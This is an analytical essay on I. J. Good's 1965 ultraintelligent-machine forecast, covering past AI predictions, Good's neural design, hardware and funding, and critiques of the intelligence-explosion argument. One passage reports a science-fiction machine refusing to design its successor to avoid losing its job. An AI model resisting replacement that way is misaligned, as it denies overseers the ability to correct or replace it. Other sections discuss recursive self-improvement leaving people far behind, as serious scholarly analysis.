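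Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, from operating earth-moving equipment to some kinds of problem solving. This isn't conclusive, since in economics people can have a comparative advantage even when machines do every job better, as long as the machines' lead is smaller in some jobs than in others. Simon also distinguished what machines could do "technologically" from what it would be economical to have them do. Read literally, Simon's forecast was bolder than Good's, with an earlier date and without the qualifier "more probable than not". If Simon's "will" meant 95%, his forecast scored 0.90.

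Some other famous examples are less reliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser found many errors in the article. Minsky did write in 1967 that people would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence "within a generation".

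Others were more cautious. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky said that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could eventually learn to read handwriting faster than people. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, asked how long he would have to wait and added, "Will I live so long?"

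Most early AI researchers published no date. Muehlhauser suspects that doubters had less reason to publish one. If so, the published forecasts make the field look more optimistic than it was. A survey avoids part of this problem. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked computer scientists working in or near the field when computers would reach adult human intelligence. By Muehlhauser's figures, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50.

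Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63 respondents and gives the median answer as fifty years, or 2022. That was a longer wait than the median in almost every survey since. Respondents had no option between 20 years and 50, however, so Grace points out that people who expected 35 years may have chosen 50. In 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, no system matched an adult in every area, so even the fifty-year answers were too early.

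Between 27% and 59% of these researchers expected success by the end of 2000, which was Good's deadline and 28 years after the survey. The share was about 36% if those who chose 50 years had in mind dates spread evenly between that option and the one before it. They were also answering about a less capable machine than Good's. Good was probably more optimistic than most people in the field, but many of them would have agreed with him.

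### The record of dated predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tried to judge such forecasts as a group. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had searched the literature published since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the middle of a range or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance. He made no adjustment when the forecaster meant a superintelligent machine.

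The experts often disagreed by fifty years or more. Of their 62 predictions, 21 (34%) put the machine 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 predictions by non-experts (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had no visible advantage and that recent predictions might well suffer from the same errors as the failed ones.

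Two of Good's three dates, at 20 and 24 years ahead, fit the pattern, but the famous one does not. Armstrong and Sotala also found little support for the idea that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's life expectancy.

Armstrong and Sotala had a good explanation for the experts' poor performance. People develop sound judgment when they make similar decisions repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Nobody had ever built a human-level machine, so forecasters had no results to learn from. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished between "grind", which is steady work whose duration managers can estimate, and insight, which nobody can schedule. They gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that needed insight. Building Good's machine also required insight into how people think.

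*Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, explains a flaw in the comparison with failed predictions. Short-range predictions fail sooner, so they are overrepresented among past failures. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, three people predict AI in ten, twenty and thirty years respectively. If no AI has arrived by the end of 2010, six of the nine predictions have failed: three ten-year, two twenty-year and one thirty-year. Ten-year predictions make up half of the failures but only a third of all the predictions. So if past failures look just like the whole collection, the people making recent predictions must have behaved differently from their predecessors.

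The sample also has problems. In *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts describes cutting it from 95 predictions to 65, mainly by removing survey results, duplicates, repeated predictions by the same person and entries that weren't about general AI. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of those 65 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. People who choose to publish a date also tend to give an earlier one than similar people answering surveys. AI Impacts found that the difference was often about ten years.

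Even after this cleaning, predictions from before and after 2000 place the machine a similar number of years ahead. That is some evidence that forecasters weren't responding much to what was happening in AI. The exceptions are the six predictions from before 1980, which all fell below the overall median of 30 years. If early and late forecasters had been alike, the chance of all six falling below the median would be (1/2)^6, or 1.6%. The early public optimism was therefore probably real, but six predictions are weak evidence for a law about AI forecasts.

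### Forecasters who expected too little

The past two years are evidence against concluding from this history that AI always takes longer than people expect. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most underestimated progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public missed by the most. AI researchers came closer. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that when they promised something in six months, it tended to take six to eighteen months.

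Todd's own forecasts were among the wrong ones. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to reach 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be 80% reliable at software tasks that take a person three hours, and it reached that level in April.

Forecasts about mathematics missed by the most. In December 2024 more than a thousand AI researchers answered a survey on when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, but OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%. That forecast scores 0.86, which is worse than Good's score would be even if he had meant 90% by "more probable than not".

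Some recent forecasts were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median survey forecasts with the results at the end of that year. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. They expected 60% on the computer-use test OSWorld, where the result was 72.6%, and their forecast for the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench was 20 points too low. Their best forecast was over a single year and on a benchmark with a clear starting point, but their two larger errors again underestimated progress.

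These results are hard to compare with the older record. Todd counted many forecasts, but they all depended on the same trend, so a single mistake about the speed of AI progress could have produced most of the misses. The forecasts also covered test scores and revenue a year or two ahead, whereas Good was predicting a machine that nobody knew how to build. Recent forecasters could underestimate progress on benchmarks and still be too optimistic about ultraintelligence.

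Todd's forecasts could be checked and corrected much sooner than Good's. Todd traces the early misses to uncertainty at the start of 2025 about whether a recent acceleration would last, which led to numbers halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had corrected this by the end of that year, and the later forecasts were more accurate. Good's deadline was more than 36 years away when he set it, and he was 84 when it passed.

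## What the date rested on: the design, the hardware and the money

Good never explained how he arrived at his date, the end of the twentieth century. Building the machine by then required a workable design, hardware that could run it and somebody to pay for it, and he wrote enough about all three for later readers to check them. He expected that by about 1980, some twenty years before his date, large computers would run at a billion pulses per second, and people and computers working closely together would get results impressive enough to attract large grants.

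Much of Good's design was right, though the pulses he expected came twenty years late. The money he thought people might raise arrived almost on time, but it wasn't enough to produce an ultraintelligent machine.

### Assemblies and subassemblies

Good took the design from his extension of Hebb's theory of cell assemblies. He assumed that an assembly spreads over the cortex (the brain's outer layer) and suppresses most other activity for the half second or so that it is active. A ten-second sentence would then activate about twenty assemblies in a row.

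The subassemblies stay active longer than the assembly they belong to, typically by ten seconds and sometimes by minutes. The next assembly to fire is roughly the one with the most support from the senses and the subassemblies still active.

Good's example was reciting pi, which the songwriter Tom Lehrer could do to several hundred digits. If no run of six digits occurs twice in that stretch, the last six always determine the next one, so 415926 is always followed by 5. If each digit has its own assembly, whose subassemblies die away at different rates, the subassemblies still active at any moment indicate which digits came up recently and in what order, which is all the reciter needs to produce the next digit.

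Good wanted each memory to use many neurons and each neuron to take part in many memories. He estimated the size of an assembly by comparing the brain to a punched card in a library catalogue. Each subject heading punches v holes at random out of N possible positions, and the cards can vary most when about half the positions have holes. For a card with twenty headings, this means

(1 − v/N)²⁰ = 1/2,

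so each heading should use about 3.4% of the positions, or roughly a thirtieth. Good took the number twenty from the game of twenty questions and concluded that a word might occupy a thirtieth of the cortex. He admitted that this was little better than a guess.

Good defined the meaning of a statement by how hearing it raises or lowers the chance that each assembly fires next. For each assembly, he proposed dividing the chance that it fires if the listener hears the statement by the chance if the listener hears its denial, then taking the logarithm of the result. If "it is raining" makes the thought of an umbrella four times as likely as "it is not raining" does, the value for the umbrella is log 4. The meaning of the sentence is the full list of these values.

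Current language models resemble this in one respect. They turn the words so far into a probability for every possible next word, so whatever meaning a sentence has in the model must show up in those probabilities. The mechanism is different, because the model stores numbers computed from the earlier words and reuses them for each new word, whereas Good described groups of neurons that echo and fade. His theory described the task fairly well, but engineers didn't need it to build a network that could perform the task.

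### Two ways to change a connection

In Good's learning rule, each connection between artificial neurons has one of a fixed set of strengths. A connection that helps switch a neuron on or off has a small chance of going up one step in strength, and one that stays idle long enough has a small chance of going down one step. If the chance of going up were 1 in 100, an experience that used a million connections would strengthen about 10,000 of them. Good wanted the chances to be small because the strengths would otherwise change too quickly for the machine to be useful.

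The rule is local, meaning that a connection's strength depends only on how much the machine uses it, so a connection that regularly helps produce wrong answers also gets stronger. Good expected a teacher to correct this with rewards and punishments, but his rule has no step that carries a reward back to the connections, among billions, that produced the right answer.

Gradient descent, the method that developers use to train all the leading models, supplies that step. A computer measures the network's error on some examples and works out, for every connection, how much a slight increase in strength would raise or lower the error. It then changes all the strengths at once:

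new strength = old strength − step size × slope of the error.

Backpropagation finds the slopes efficiently by working backwards from the network's output. Control engineers were using similar mathematics to plan flight paths in the early 1960s, but backpropagation became popular for neural networks only after 1986.

Developers start by training a language model to predict text. The error for each word is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that word, so a probability of 1% counts as an error of 4.6 and a probability of 50% as 0.7. Good proposed this rule in 1952 for scoring forecasts. In the 1965 paper he also mentioned predicting words in a text, as a familiar use of simple probability models. He doesn't seem to have combined the scoring rule with word prediction, and planned to teach his machine by reward and punishment.

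Good saw the problem that text prediction would later solve. A vocabulary of 30,000 words contains about 450 million pairs, and nobody could collect enough text to measure how strongly every pair is associated. People can connect words without such measurements. Someone who has never seen "ferry" and "fare" together can still link them, because "bus" goes with "fare" and a ferry is similar to a bus. Good thought a machine would need some grasp of meaning to do the same, perhaps by sorting words into clumps. A network that learns to predict text represents "ferry" and "bus" with similar numbers because they occur in similar sentences, so what it learns about one carries over to the other.

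Reward and punishment come afterwards, when developers reward a model for answers that people rate highly and for solutions that a computer can check. They have used this heavily in "reasoning models", which work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* combines many benchmarks into one index. The best models have gained 14 points a year on it since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models of the older kind. Reasoning models also use more computing per answer, so reinforcement may not account for all of the gain, but Good was right to expect a lot from it.

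| What Good expected | Leading models in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A very large artificial neural network | The same | Right |
| Ultraparallel working | Thousands of graphics processors working together | Right |
| Great facility with ordinary language | The same | Right |
| An ordinary computer and a retrieval system at the machine's command | Models run programs and search for documents | Right |
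| Teaching by reward and punishment, as with a child | Text prediction first, then reward and punishment | Partly right |
| Strengths that change at random, with use | Gradient descent | Wrong |
| A robot body, to make teaching easier | Training mostly on text and images, without a body | Wrong so far |
| Radio links between neurons | Numbers in a computer's memory | Wrong |

A network in which any neuron might connect with any other needs an enormous amount of wire. To avoid this, Good suggested giving each artificial neuron a tiny radio transmitter and receiver. Two neighbours would connect by sharing a frequency, and the accuracy of the tuning would set the strength of the connection.

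Good mistakenly thought of an artificial neuron as a physical object. The neurons in a current model exist only as arithmetic. Their connection strengths are numbers in memory, and the same circuits do the calculations for one group of neurons after another. Good expected an ordinary computer to assist the neural network, but engineers ended up running the network on the computer. This also undermined his cost estimate, which he had calculated per neuron.

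### Pulses, neurons and processors

Good was more confident about the speed of computers than about the ultraintelligent machine. He wrote that computers would "surely" reach a billion pulses per second by 1980. The Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of the late 1970s, ran at 80 million. In March 2000, twenty years after Good's date, AMD and Intel released the first personal computer processors to reach a billion.

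The delay did limited harm because Good had already seen that speed alone probably wouldn't be enough. He estimated that such a computer would be about a million times as fast as a neuron, but that the cortex had five billion neurons, all able to work at once. A computer that did one thing at a time would therefore be 5,000 times slower than the cortex, even without counting the thousands of connections on each neuron. He wasn't certain of this, because electronic parts are more reliable than neurons and the machine might need fewer operations than the brain.

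Later hardware supported the argument for parallel working. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 graphics processor now used as a unit of computing power, runs at just under two billion pulses per second, about twice the speed of those chips from 2000. But each H100 contains nearly 17,000 small processors. Good guessed that a machine would need millions of parallel units to compete with the brain at recall, and sixty H100s contain about a million. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI.

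Good's figure of five billion neurons was too low, at about a third of the 16 billion or so that Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted in the human cortex in 2009. That error is small compared with the uncertainty about how much computing the neurons do. The University of Manchester's *A real-time simulation of the human brain* starts from 100 billion neurons in the whole brain, with 10,000 inputs each, and arrives at 10¹⁶ connections per second. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* gives a range from about 30 trillion to 10²⁵ operations per second, a 300-billion-fold difference.

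At the end of 2000, the world's fastest computer, IBM's ASCI White, performed about 4.9 trillion operations per second on the standard test, a sixth of the lowest estimate for the brain. About 2,000 such machines would have been needed to match one human brain on the Manchester figure, counting one operation for each connection.

The hardware was ready in time by another of Good's measures, the number of components. He thought engineers could make up for a lack of ingenuity with size. He suggested that a well-designed machine might become ultraintelligent with a billion components, and a much more careless design with ten trillion. ASCI White's six terabytes of memory come to about 48 trillion bits, each with its own transistor, so the machine had several times the larger number. But it had only 8,192 processors, and nearly all of that memory was idle at any instant, a waste Good had complained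 about in ordinary computers.

Good's idea that size could make up for a lack of ingenuity has held up better than the rest of his hardware argument. Since 2020, by Epoch AI's figures, developers have multiplied the computing used to train the leading language models by about five every year, or roughly 10,000 in total. That happens to be the ratio between Good's careless machine and his careful one. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run of known size, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. ASCI White would have needed 3.2 million years to do the same work. Later models have probably used more computing, but companies publish few figures.

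Some of the growth comes from longer training runs, and that can't continue for long. Runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. Leading models should reach that limit around 2027. After that, developers who want to keep up the pace will have to add chips faster.

### A machine worth a million economists

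Good based his estimate of an ultraintelligent machine's worth on the value of John Maynard Keynes. The economist C. F. Carter had put Keynes's value to the world at £100,000 million or more, about three years of Britain's national income at the time. Good called this amount a keynes. He thought a machine that far surpassed Keynes, and gave the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, might be worth a million keynes, or a megakeynes.

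Good assumed that each artificial neuron would cost ten dollars, so a hundred billion dollars would buy ten billion of them, perhaps enough to simulate a whole person. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a millikeynes (a thousandth of a keynes). The table converts his figures at the 1964 exchange rate of $2.80 to the pound and adjusts them for US consumer prices, which have risen a little more than tenfold since then.

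| | In 1964 | In 2026 dollars, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| One millikeynes, the money Good thought people might raise | £100 million, or $280 million | $3 billion |
| Ten billion artificial neurons | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
| One keynes | £100 billion, or $280 billion | $3 trillion |
| One megakeynes, the value of the machine | £10¹⁷ | $3 × 10¹⁸ |

A gamble breaks even when the chance of success times the prize equals the stake. With a stake of £10⁸ and a prize of £10¹⁷, the chance is

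10⁸ / 10¹⁷ = 10⁻⁹,

or one in a billion. An online transcription of the paper has "108" at this point, with a note to check the superscript. The figure may have started as 10⁻⁸, which would be ten times the break-even chance, but Good's own numbers give one in a billion.

Almost any stake looks reasonable for a prize that large, so the calculation is of very little use in judging whether a millikeynes would be enough. At ten dollars a neuron, a millikeynes would have bought 28 million neurons, about half a percent of the cortex by Good's count. Engineers would have had to cut the price to about six cents a neuron to build the whole cortex for that sum.

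The calculation also leaves out a worry Good raised on the same page about the machine's value, that "the sign is uncertain". If a successful machine has a 60% chance of being worth a megakeynes and a 40% chance of doing equal harm, its expected value is a fifth of a megakeynes. The break-even chance of success is then five in a billion, which still seems tiny. But if harm is at least as likely as benefit, the expected value is zero or less, and no chance of success would justify the spending.

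### How the money came

Good expected large grants after about 1980, and governments provided them. Japan started its Fifth Generation computer project in 1982. The US Defense Department's Strategic Computing Initiative, which ran from 1983 to 1993, spent about $1 billion on machine intelligence and the hardware for it. Adjusted for inflation, that is very close to one millikeynes, and it was spent when Good had expected. Little of it went on neural networks, and neither programme came close to producing an ultraintelligent machine.

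Present spending is far larger. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026 and expected to spend $720–740 billion over the year. Amazon's share of the annual total was the largest, at about $220 billion, and Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that the spending had pushed the company's free cash flow below zero. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

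Some of this spending pays for ordinary cloud computing. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) attributes about three quarters of the biggest firms' spending to AI. By that estimate, the four companies were spending about $550 billion a year on AI. At that rate, they would spend a millikeynes every two days and Good's hundred billion, in today's money, in about two years.

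Good had one machine in mind, though, and most of this equipment serves paying customers or belongs to companies that don't build the leading models. Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI computing power lies outside the top developers. A single developer's spending is a closer comparison. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, or about three millikeynes. It spent $433 million in all of 2023.

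Good joked that even a millikeynes might be hard to raise "without first building the machine!" He was nearly right, since the largest sums came after 2022, once ChatGPT had given investors a working product to look at. Most of the money came from companies expecting a profit, whereas Good had expected donors.

### Why it took longer

Someone who went back to the year 2000 knowing everything about AI in 2026 would have been short of computing power. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020 to train GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT. ASCI White, the world's fastest computer in 2000, would have needed 2,000 years to do the same. Better methods would have shortened that to 20 years if they cut the work by a factor of 100, or to two years if they cut it by 1,000. With exclusive use of ASCI White, that person might have produced something like GPT-3 after a few years, but nothing like the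 models of 2026.

Too little funding can't be the main reason nobody had built the machine by 2000. More money would have helped, but even Good's full price would not have bought enough computing. His hundred billion dollars was worth about $555 billion in 2000, enough for some 5,000 copies of ASCI White at about $110 million each. If electricity and connecting the machines had cost nothing, running them for a year would have provided two and a half times the computing used to train GPT-3, but only about a six-hundredth of that used to train Grok 4.

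Spending better explains the pace since then. By Epoch AI's figures, the cost of training a leading model has risen by a factor of 3.5 a year, while the computing used has risen by a factor of five. On a logarithmic scale, extra spending accounts for more than three quarters of the growth in computing, and cheaper computing accounts for the rest.

Data was a smaller obstacle, although Good badly underestimated how much the machine would need. He thought nobody could learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and that computers could already store that many. At ten words each, that is 100 million words. Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), around 100,000 times as much. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the magazine Transformer, says that each major model used orders of magnitude more data than the one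 before. But much of the text needed for a smaller model existed by 2000. Google said in June of that year that it had indexed 560 million web pages in full. At perhaps 500 words a page, that is about 280 billion words, close to the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

The effect of missing methods is harder to separate from that of missing hardware. In 1964 nobody was training large networks with backpropagation, and the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, dates from 2017. But researchers had used backpropagation since the 1980s without getting results anything like those of current models. It became dominant only after 2012, when a team in Toronto used two graphics processors to win an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Without enough computing power, researchers had no good way to find out which methods would work on a large scale. Good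 expected to settle the design by trial and error, but for decades large trials cost too much.

Speed alone wasn't enough either. Grace (2015) quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in the late 1990s that the biggest supercomputers were within a factor of a hundred of the human mind and that their successors a decade later would be "more than powerful enough". Nobody could make IBM's Roadrunner think, although in 2008 it reached a thousand trillion operations per second, about thirty times the lowest estimate for the brain.

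One reason is that Good and Moravec both asked what it takes to run a mind, while most of the difficulty was in training one. At the Manchester rate, a brain performs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations in its first twenty years, and training Grok 4 took about 80 times as many. Good expected to raise his machine like a child, but machines have so far needed much more experience than a child gets.

More computing power hasn't always led to better AI models in recent years. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a very large model trained mainly on text prediction, disappointed many people in February 2025. Josh You of Epoch AI told the publication Transformer that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic. Developers then made more progress with reinforcement learning than they had by making models larger.

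Insufficient computing power is the best single explanation of why Good's date was too early. Inadequate methods are nearly as good an explanation, and the two are hard to separate. Neither fully explains why the machine still didn't exist in late 2026, when developers had far more computing power and many more methods than Good had imagined. That November, Epoch AI gave six leading models some of its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee. Closing the rest of the gap may take only more computing power, or it may require another idea as important as backpropagation. Nobody can yet estimate the date or the cost.

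## From designing machines to an intelligence explosion: the argument premise by premise

A machine that arrives decades late could still set off the intelligence explosion that Good described. He argued for the explosion in two sentences, which contain four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
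3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

The first step is Good's definition, and hardly anyone would dispute the second. The third follows almost directly, though "better" can mean two things. The machine could certainly design better machines than any person could, but an explosion requires it to design one better than itself. It can do that if it outdoes the whole team that built it and if a better machine is possible. A better machine would be impossible only if the first ultraintelligent machine people built were already as good as any machine can be.

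Even if a machine could design a better one, it also doesn't follow that it would. Good mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refused to do so because it didn't want to lose its job. He didn't think this a serious obstacle, since the machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment. His answer covers a machine that fears being replaced, but not one that has no interest in improvement or whose owners forbid it.

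The fourth step doesn't follow from the third. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good assumed, without saying so, that the process can repeat, with the first machine designing a second, the second a third, and so on. The fourth step also requires that each gain make the next one at least as easy, and that no outside limit, such as a shortage of electricity, stop the process before people are far behind.

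AI researchers are much less certain than Good was. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a survey in which their median estimate was a 20% chance of explosive growth two years after high-level machine intelligence.

### Three sequences of improvement

Suppose each machine designs the next, and the first scores 1 on some scale of intelligence. The table shows the scores of later machines in three sequences. In the first, every machine is 10% better than the last. In the second, the gain halves each time, and in the third, the gain grows by ten percentage points each time.

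| Improvements made | 10%, 10%, 10%, … | 10%, 5%, 2.5%, … | 10%, 20%, 30%, … |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.18 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 | 3.60 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 | 67 |
| 20 | 6.73 | 1.21 | 731,000 |

Every machine in the table designs a better one, so Good's third step is true in all three columns. But the middle column levels off about a fifth above its starting level, however many machines follow. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) makes this objection with a similar example, in which a system improves itself forever but never exceeds double its original intelligence.

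The percentage gain grows only in the right-hand sequence. Whether the left-hand sequence is an explosion depends on how long each improvement takes. If each improvement adds 10%, a hundredfold increase takes about 48 of them, which would take eleven months at one a week and nearly five centuries at one a decade.

Even the right-hand sequence never reaches infinity if each improvement takes the same time, but Good's argument doesn't require it to. Ord gives the example of growth of 10%, 20% and 30% in successive months, and warns against reading such figures as the start of a run to infinity. He shows that growth reaches infinity only if the time between improvements shrinks towards zero fast enough, as it does in Solomonoff's "speed explosion".

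### Chalmers's reconstruction

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that anyone who rejected its conclusion would have to say which premise was false. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries, restates it in three premises:

1. There will be human-level AI within centuries (the equivalence premise).
2. Within decades of that, there will be AI that is more intelligent than people (the extension premise).
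3. Within further decades, there will be AI as far beyond the smartest people as people are beyond a mouse (the amplification premise).

Each premise holds only if there are no "defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Situational defeaters include catastrophes and resource shortages. Motivational defeaters include a lack of interest or a decision not to build a successor, as in Good's science fiction story. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, agrees with Chalmers that disinclination is the most likely defeater, though neither thinks it very likely.

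Chalmers's timetable is far looser than Good's. Human-level AI in 2200 would satisfy his first premise, so the failure of Good's date is no evidence against that premise. Good also began with a machine already far beyond human level, whereas Chalmers starts from a less capable one and therefore needs the extension premise to get past human level.

The extension premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue about Chalmers's argument, Awret (2012) explains that the method must be "extendible", meaning that applying more of it produces more intelligence. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't extend that method to produce a child ten times as clever. Machine learning looks more promising because developers can add data and computing power. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no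 method is extendible without limit. Chalmers answered that this premise needs only a small extension beyond human intelligence.

The argument depends most on the amplification premise. This premise rests on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. McDermott replied that the gains could shrink until they reach a limit, as in the middle column of the table. Chalmers pointed out that his definitions exclude this, since each system in his series must exceed the last by at least some fixed amount.

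That answers McDermott's formal point but leaves open whether such a series of systems is possible. Another critic, Igor Aleksander, thought that design ability might rise more slowly than intelligence. A fixed minimum improvement also doesn't guarantee compounding growth. If every machine adds 0.1 to a starting score of 1, a hundredfold increase takes 990 improvements, compared with about 48 if each machine scores 10% higher than the last.

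### What supports the growth assumptions

Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis in 2010 with the example of Alan Turing. He suggested that a relatively small gap in design ability between Turing and an average person seems to have made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, finds two faults with this. First, the example comes from the beginning of computing, when many easy discoveries remained, so it isn't evidence that later gains will keep pace. Second, it equates intelligence with design ability, but many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and worse at designing computers. The first criticism is as serious for Good as for Chalmers, but the second does little to weaken Good's argument, because his machine is by definition better than people at design.

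Thorstad argues that sustained runaway growth is so unusual that predicting it requires very strong evidence. He cites a 1960 model that fitted the past growth of the world's population and predicted an infinite population by 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over eight billion.

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the Singularity*, reply partly by defending a weak version of the hypothesis, which they argue is much easier to support than the strong version and nearly as worrying for safety. They also think evidence from machine learning makes the strong growth assumptions plausible. The weak version seems closer to what Good needed, since people could fall far behind during a burst of progress that later slowed.

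### Returns on intelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, tried to replace Good's "unquestionably" with something people could estimate. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he asks how much extra intelligence an AI would gain by using the intelligence it already has to improve its hardware or software.

He illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. In a reactor, each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

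Fermi's reactor ran at a k of 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The growth was slow enough to control because about 0.6% of neutrons come out late and the reaction couldn't grow without them. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the late neutrons, the doubling time would have been a tenth of a second. The speed of the reaction therefore depended on the delay between generations as well as on k. Yudkowsky uses the reactor as an illustration and warns that it isn't evidence about AI.

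Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes:

- If k is below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle". Each further gain requires exponentially more computing, and a million machines as clever as John von Neumann achieve only a little more than one.
- If k is slightly above 1, there is an "intelligence combustion". AI gradually speeds up the whole economy until it doubles in somewhere between a month and a year.
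- If k is well above 1 and the delays are short, there is an "intelligence explosion", and one AI improves itself far faster than the rest of the world can respond.

Yudkowsky's main evidence for the third outcome comes from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the earlier step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so gains in intelligence apparently didn't become exponentially harder. People have also never been able to use their discoveries to make their brains larger or faster, but an AI could. The fossil evidence is thin, however, because it covers only one line of descent, and what is hard for natural selection may not be hard for engineers, or vice versa.

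The line at k = 1 matters less than it seems to, because a process whose gains shrink toward zero could still leave people far behind. Suppose each gain is k times as large as the one before, with k below 1. The gains then add up to the first gain divided by (1 − k). If the first gain is 10% of the starting level and k is 0.5, the total is 20%. If k is 0.99, the total is 1,000%, and the machine ends up eleven times as intelligent as it began.

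### Intelligence as a quantity

All these calculations assume that "10% more intelligent" means something. Researchers don't agree on what intelligence is, and Ord adds that even if they agreed which of two systems was more intelligent, they would still need a way to measure the difference.

The same chess results can show linear or exponential growth, depending on the scale. A rating gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If every new program is 100 points stronger than the last, the ratings rise in a straight line, but the odds of beating any particular opponent multiply by 1.78 each time, which is exponential growth.

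Thorstad uses chess ratings as evidence that intelligence grows slowly, because exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear increases in ratings. Measured by the odds of winning, the same results would look exponential, so this evidence is weaker than it appears. But a believer in the explosion can't just choose whichever scale gives the steeper curve. Thorstad notes that anyone who measures intelligence by transistors per chip must accept that computers became 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022.

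The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure people devise will reflect human concerns. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so rapid growth in it would matter. His reply seems right, but it doesn't supply a scale. Good can do without one in his third step, which only ranks one machine above another, but he needs one in his fourth, where he claims that machines will leave people "far behind".

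Hutter shows how a scale can create an infinity that isn't really there. Suppose 1 stands for perfect chess and a program's skill rises steadily from 0 to 1. On the scale 1/(1 − skill), a skill of 0.5 becomes 2, 0.99 becomes 100, and 1 becomes infinite, even though the program has only learned to play perfectly.

Hutter also distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion. He imagines a society of minds living inside a computer. If the computer speeds up the minds and their simulated world equally, the inhabitants notice no change, while outside observers see activity too fast to follow and eventually only noise. Neither group sees anyone become more intelligent. Speed alone might still be enough for Good's purposes, because a society that did a thousand years of ordinary research in one year would leave people far behind.

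### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of computer chip research fell by a factor of 18. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling only because companies put far more people and money into the work. Thorstad expects AI researchers to run into the same problem, because the difficulty lies in the subject, not in whoever studies it.

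The usual reply is that AI researchers don't have to remove the difficulty if their numbers grow fast enough to overcome it. Ord shows this by adapting a standard model of economic growth. In the model,

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β,

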